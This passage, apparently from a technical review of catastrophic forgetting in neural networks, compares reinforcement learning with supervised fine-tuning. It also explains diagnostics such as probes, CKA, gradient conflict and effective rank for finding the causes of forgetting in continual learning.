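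In one study, researchers trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, varied the settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and retaining old abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed while the model learned the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial forgetting. On chemistry questions, supervised models with 7 and 14 billion weights faced the same trade-off as the model with 3 billion, so the benefit of size that Ramasesh and colleagues found in image classifiers did not appear.

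Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the model's answers move from its original ones on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0(\cdot|x)$ and $\pi(\cdot|x)$ are the probabilities that the original model and the trained model assign to each possible answer to $x$. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

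They studied this in a small image network that had to label each digit with any digit of the same parity. Suppose the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.16 on an image of a 4, so it is right 80% of the time. Training could raise all five to 0.198, or it could raise the label 0 to 0.95 and lower the other four to 0.01. Both make the network right 99% of the time. If the remaining 1% is split equally among the odd labels, the KL divergence between the original and new outputs is 0.43 in the first case and 2.09 in the second. Reinforcement learning rewards any even label, so it tends to find solutions like the first. Supervised training can force the second if every even digit in the training data is labeled 0.

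In this network, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while how far the hidden activations moved explained only 52% to 55%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out the labels that solve the digit task with the smallest KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the answers the network learned to give mattered more than the training algorithm.

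Reinforcement learning also changed the language models' representations less than supervised fine-tuning did. Shenfeld and colleagues compared representations of Wikipedia paragraphs in models that had learned the new task about equally well. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 means no change.

### Replications and objections

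Later studies mostly support the finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that another family of models lost a negligible amount of instruction-following ability after reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites a study that found less forgetting with reinforcement learning across a sequence of multimodal tasks, which is closer to continual learning than training on a single new task.

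*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage to training on the model's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass reduced it.

The KL explanation is less certain. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) repeated the comparison on a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and found that KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models' outputs changed by almost the same amount on another measure, yet one model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. In the same study, the model trained with reinforcement learning forgot very little, but it had improved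 on mathematics by only 2.4 points.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) develops a theory using a toy model with one cluster of old answers and one of new answers. Its reinforcement-learning objective protects the old cluster, but the objective's target explicitly includes the old behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues used no term that did this, so the theory does not directly explain their result.

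How much a model forgets also depends on the source of the supervised answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers written by a large Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma 3 model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. The smaller Qwen3 model even scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark outside its training data, than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

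Another objection is that researchers may have chosen poor settings for supervised fine-tuning. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain: SFT Forgets Far Less than You Think* (2026) compares methods after choosing each one's settings for both new learning and retention. It cites evidence that smaller learning rates can reduce the loss of general abilities with little effect on new learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tried five learning rates for supervised fine-tuning of their language models, none below 0.00001, so they may have missed its best trade-off between new learning and retention.

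Developers of large models still use replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super, an open language model, by training it on a mix of new examples, some of its original training data, and answers that the unmodified model had generated.

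## Which diagnostics tell the causes apart?

A series of tests on the same network can separate recency bias, readout misalignment and feature forgetting, though no single test can. Tests of accuracy and scores show how much of the lost accuracy is due to each cause. Comparing representations and gradients then helps explain how that accuracy was lost.

The researcher has to plan the tests before training starts, because they require copies of the network saved just before it learns the old classes, just after, and at the end. They also require held-out labelled images of every class and a fixed set of classes to choose among, so that the choice does not get harder as the stream goes on.

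### Accuracy after every few steps

The first test is to measure accuracy on the old classes every few training steps. This need not take much compute. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues note that 1,000 randomly chosen test images per task give nearly the same result as the full test set. At 50% accuracy, the standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.6 points, so the researcher can ignore smaller changes in the curve.

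A sharp drop in accuracy followed by recovery is a stability gap. A slow decline suggests that small amounts of interference are adding up. If accuracy was never high, the network did not learn the classes well, which is common in single-pass training.

A biased output layer and a damaged representation can produce the same drop in accuracy, so the curve shows when the drop happened but not what caused it. Accuracy on the next few images in the stream cannot replace this test, because a classifier can score well on them without using the images, as Hammoud and colleagues showed.

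### Where the wrong answers go

The next step is to group classes by age, meaning how long ago each last appeared in the stream, and build a confusion matrix with correct age groups as rows and predicted age groups as columns. Recency bias is likely if new classes receive much more than an even share of the errors on images from old classes. If most of those errors are confusions among the old classes, recency bias is not the main problem.

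A network can also mistake old classes for new ones because they look alike. If trucks arrive after cars, even a network without any recency bias will label some cars as trucks. A network trained on all the classes together gives a baseline for these errors. The confusion matrix also can't show whether the new class's score is too high on all images or the representations of the two classes have merged.

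### Weight lengths and average scores

The researcher can look for the bias directly in the output layer, without using any images, by averaging the bias terms and the lengths of the weight vectors within each age group.

Recency bias usually comes with longer weight vectors for new classes, but in online learning vector length can be a misleading sign of the bias. In *UER*, Lin, Qiao and colleagues (2023) trained a network in a single pass over CIFAR-100, in two stages of 50 classes each, with one shared output layer and 5,000 stored images. With plain replay, the old classes had longer weight vectors but lower accuracy than the new ones.

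| | First 50 classes | Last 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 17.7 | 36.9 |
| Average length of weight vectors | 2.08 | 1.86 |
| Average bias term | −0.22 | 0.22 |

When Lin and colleagues removed the effect of weight-vector lengths and bias terms at test time by scoring with cosines, accuracy on the old classes fell further, to 12.7%. The bias toward the new classes was therefore mainly in the directions of the weight vectors, and the greater lengths of the old classes' vectors partly offset it. Weight aligning would have lengthened the new vectors by 12% to match the old ones, and probably increased the bias.

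Average class scores are more informative than the length of the weight vectors alone because they also reflect the vectors' direction and the bias terms. Measuring them requires held-out images, with equal numbers from each class. For each class, the researcher averages its score over images of the other classes, so that confident correct answers don't inflate the result. If the averages are higher for recent classes, those classes have an advantage on images of other classes.

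To estimate how much accuracy is lost to recency bias, a researcher can freeze the network and add a constant offset to each class's score, choosing the offsets that minimise the loss on held-out images. Any accuracy this recovers had been lost because some classes' scores were too high or too low by a constant amount. This probably understates the effect of recency bias, because an offset cannot correct the direction of a weight vector. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) argues that the bias is present throughout the network, not only in its last layer. But offsets may also correct a shift in scores caused by representation drift, so some of the recovered accuracy may have been lost to drift instead.

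### A refitted output layer

The researcher then fits a linear probe as a new output layer, using labelled training images from all the classes in the test. The lost accuracy that the probe cannot recover is feature forgetting. Lanzillotta and colleagues call the loss in output accuracy "shallow" forgetting and the loss that remains with a probe "deep" forgetting.

The comparison is fair only if the researcher also fitted a probe just after the network learned the classes, using the same images and the same amount of training. Otherwise, the probe's extra training can hide losses in the representation. Even then, the researcher can tell whether the old features survived only by comparing the network with one that was never trained on the old classes. Finding out whether lost features faded or came to overlap requires a feature-level method, such as the crosscoder that Masip and colleagues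 used.

### Dividing up 70 lost points

Suppose a network learns ten classes together, and both the network and a probe score 90% on held-out images. The stream then contains only two of those classes for a long time. Afterward, the researcher tests the network on all ten again, so the choice is no harder than before.

| Test | Accuracy (%) | Points recovered | Likely cause of that part of the loss |
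|---|---|---|---|
| Network as it is | 20 | | |
| Offsets recalibrated | 45 | 25 | Bias towards recent classes |
| Output layer refitted | 78 | 33 | Other readout misalignment |
| Just after learning | 90 | 12, not recovered | Feature forgetting |

Of the 70 lost points, 25 thus come from bias, 33 from other misalignment and 12 from feature forgetting. The output layer accounts for the first two, a total of 58 points, which a researcher who still had the old data could recover without changing the representation.

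The 12-point drop in probe accuracy looks more serious compared with what the representation had gained. If a probe scored 70% before the network learned the ten classes and 90% afterward, the network lost 12 of the 20 points it gained, a relative forgetting of 60%.

The share of forgetting attributed to bias or to misalignment depends on which is corrected first. Suppose the correct class for an image originally led by 1 point, and bias and misalignment each reduced that lead by 2, so it now trails by 3. Correcting either fault alone leaves it trailing by 1, so the image is classified correctly only after the second correction, which gets all the credit. If the original lead had been 3 points, either correction alone would have been enough, and the first would get the credit.

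The researcher could instead refit the weight vectors first, holding the bias terms at their current values. If that raised accuracy to 60%, misalignment would account for 40 points and bias for 18. Averaging the results of the two orders gives 36.5 points for misalignment and 21.5 for bias. Refitting the whole layer at once would also refit its bias terms, so the offsets would have nothing left to correct and all 58 points would count as misalignment. Feature forgetting is 12 points in every case, because each procedure ends with the same refitted layer.

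### Comparing representations before and after

A researcher who wants to know how much the representation changed can pass the same images through two saved copies of the network. The most common measure of similarity is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the old and new representations, with one row per image and one column per unit, and subtract each column's mean. Then

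$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. In effect, CKA checks whether pairs of images that were similar in the old representation are still similar in the new one. It doesn't change if the whole representation rotates or grows uniformly, since neither affects the relative similarities.

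CKA can therefore be high even after total forgetting. The cat-and-dog swap reduced accuracy to 0%, but it is a half-turn about the midpoint, so CKA is exactly 1.

CKA also doesn't distinguish helpful change from harmful change. When the cat and dog clouds moved together, the classes became harder to separate. If each image kept its place within its own cloud, CKA between the representations before and after the move is about 0.71. Moving the clouds back apart would make the classes easier to separate, but CKA would be the same because swapping $X$ and $Y$ doesn't change its value.

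CKA can also exaggerate small changes. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a single image's representation far from the rest can bring CKA close to zero. Moving the representations of a whole group of images can also lower it sharply, even if the same linear boundary still separates the classes by the same margin.

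CKA can also miss serious damage. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted directions from the activations of one layer of the language model BERT, starting with those along which the activations varied least. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between networks trained from different random starts. CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97% of the directions, when a probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). The Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, when probe accuracy was 70%. The experiment used fixed networks, not a stream, but it is a good reason to report a Procrustes distance alongside CKA.

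Small samples cause another error. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that with few images and many units, ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated data. For two independent sets of random activations, each with $p$ units and $n$ images, CKA is about $p/(n+p)$. With 512 units, that is 0.05 for 10,000 images but 0.72 for 200. The inflation is smaller for real activations because they usually vary in fewer directions.

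A debiased version of CKA removes much of this error. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gets almost the same correction by shuffling how the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are paired and using the resulting scores as a baseline. This method also works for other similarity measures. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows that no unbiased estimator of CKA or the Procrustes distance exists, so no correction can remove the bias completely.

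### Conflict between old and new gradients

The tests so far examine damage that has already happened. To see whether the current updates are causing more, the researcher can compute the loss gradients separately on old and new images and take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_{\text{old}}, g_{\text{new}}) = \frac{g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|\,\|g_{\text{new}}\|}$$

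A negative cosine between the gradients of the old and new losses means that a small gradient step on the new data would raise the old loss. Computing the cosine for each layer shows which layers have conflicting gradients.

In *Drift and Dependence*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a measure tracks forgetting. They trained networks on class-incremental streams with 2,000 stored images and 20 passes over each task rather than one. Their cosine gives less weight to directions in which the gradient varies a lot from batch to batch. The table shows this cosine's correlation with the accuracy lost on an old task when a new one arrived, after adjusting for the new task's position and the old task's age.

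| Stream | Plain replay | DER++ | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | −0.95 | −0.79 | 0.08 |
| Split TinyImageNet | −0.80 | −0.65 | 0.13 |

Models trained with plain replay or DER++ forgot more of the old tasks when the gradients conflicted more. Gradient conflict did not track forgetting in iCaRL, which Gong and colleagues attribute to that method's use of distillation and a nearest-mean classifier. They computed the gradient cosines after each task switch, so some of the conflict may be a result of forgetting rather than its cause.

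The cosine can be negative even when the network retains old tasks well, so its sign alone is not a reliable warning of forgetting. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, Gong and colleagues' measure averaged about −0.5 on a stream where the network retained old tasks well and −0.85 on one where it forgot them. The researcher therefore has to compare a run's value with values from similar runs.

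For plain replay on Split CIFAR-100, disagreement among the gradients of stored images had a correlation of −0.84 with forgetting, so more disagreement went with less forgetting. If disagreement were an early sign of forgetting, as they also suggest, the correlation should be positive.

The cosine is least useful just after a switch, because the gradient on well-fitted old data is then close to zero and its direction is mostly noise. If that gradient is exactly zero, the cosine is undefined. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) found that the cosine varied more for partly conflicting tasks, in part because one gradient could be small. It calls the cosine a local diagnostic, not a complete theory of forgetting.

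Results from language models are mixed. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) took questions whose gradients conflicted with the new training and ranked them by the strength of the conflict. On the knowledge test MMLU, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights forgot 137 questions in the third with the strongest conflict and 4 in the third with the weakest. *Geometry Conflict* (2026) measured conflict between whole tasks, using a geometric measure rather than the gradient cosine. Across 1,820 pairs of tasks, the rank correlation between this measure and the immediate change in old-task scores was 0.02. Conflict may be easier to detect for individual examples than for task averages, but the two measures differ too much for a firm comparison.

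### Effective rank

The last test estimates how many directions the representation uses. Take the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix of representations, which measure how much the matrix extends in each of its main directions. The effective rank is

$$\text{eRank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6. The researcher needs only unlabeled images, but should use the same ones each time.

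In *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, Zhu and Jin (2026) linked a collapse in effective rank to forgetting in four kinds of network. A simple fully connected network and a recurrent network learned Split MNIST with separate outputs for each task (task-incremental learning). A ResNet and a two-way recurrent network learned Split CIFAR-100 with one shared output layer. Zhu and Jin do not state how many passes the networks made over the data.

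Under plain training, the effective rank of the fully connected network's representation fell from about 45 after the second task to about 12 after the fourth, while forgetting rose sharply. The ResNet's effective rank fell to a small fraction of its peak, and its accuracy dropped to about 20%. Experience replay kept the effective rank higher and accuracy near 80%. Zhu and Jin conclude that this collapse in rank is a main cause of forgetting.

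The paper's evidence linking collapse to forgetting is a resemblance between curves. It reports no correlation coefficient, and even a strong correlation would not settle the cause. Training without old data could cause both collapse and forgetting, and replay could prevent both, without either one causing the other. The pattern also fails for the paper's recurrent network on Split MNIST, which had a low effective rank under every training method, including replay, even though replay almost eliminated its forgetting.

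Effective rank can rise as classes become harder to separate. When the cat and dog clouds moved closer together, the variation between the classes shrank towards the size of the variation within them. The variation was then more equal along the two directions, so the effective rank of the centred representations rose from about 1.7 to 2.0.

In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with replay on synthetic tasks. The effective rank of a task's representation was similar whether or not the network had trained on that task, which is another reason for caution in using effective rank as a diagnostic. Overlap between features did not decide forgetting by itself, since strong features often survived it. Weak features that overlapped heavily with others were the most vulnerable.

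Better evidence would come from an intervention, like the output-layer reset that Ren and colleagues used to test their account of lost plasticity. If collapse causes forgetting, keeping the effective rank high without replaying old data should reduce forgetting.

### Testing during a live stream

A learner on a live stream may have no old data except its replay buffer. It can still run most of the tests if it keeps some of the stored images out of training.

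| Test | What is possible with only a buffer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and confusion by class age | Both, on reserved images |
| Weight lengths and bias terms | Full test, without any images |
| Average scores and offsets | Both, on reserved images, with one offset per age group if each class has few |
| Refitted output layer | A rough estimate, because a few images cannot fit many weights well |
| CKA | Debiased version, if the program saved all the reserved images' earlier representations at the same step |
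| Gradient conflict | Full test, at the cost of computing the two gradients separately |
| Effective rank | A rough estimate, which cannot exceed the number of images |

Relative forgetting can be calculated only if someone planned for it in advance. Otherwise, there is no network that skipped the old classes to compare the learner with, and no way to go back and fit a probe from before the learner learned them.

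Testing a network on images it has replayed overstates how well it remembers their class. The network may have trained on each image hundreds of times, so it can still classify those images correctly when it no longer recognises the rest of the class. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) found that replay keeps a network's weights in a region that suits the old tasks, but that the network can overfit the stored examples and generalise less well. Gong and colleagues add that even a buffer that starts as a fair random sample may become unrepresentative, because the network adapts its features to the stored images.

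Nearly every test is distorted when it is run on replayed images, because the model has already trained on them. Accuracy on these images is too high, and offsets fitted to them underestimate the bias. Their gradients are close to zero, so the measured conflict is mostly noise. *Rethinking Experience Replay* nevertheless fits its correction for recency bias on the replay buffer, which avoids holding out any training images, and reports that the correction works. The correction is therefore a reasonable remedy, but it doesn't reliably measure how large the bias was.

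Caccia and colleagues check for this overfitting by comparing stored images with held-out images of the same class. For each stored image, they find the held-out image with the most similar representation and record the cosine similarity between the two representations. If this similarity falls for older classes, the network is overfitting to its stored images.

Reserving images leaves fewer for the network to learn from. A tenth of a 1,000-image buffer is only 100 images, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points at 50% accuracy. With 100 classes, that is one image per class. This is enough to detect a collapse in accuracy on old classes, but not to reliably divide the loss as finely as in the invented case.
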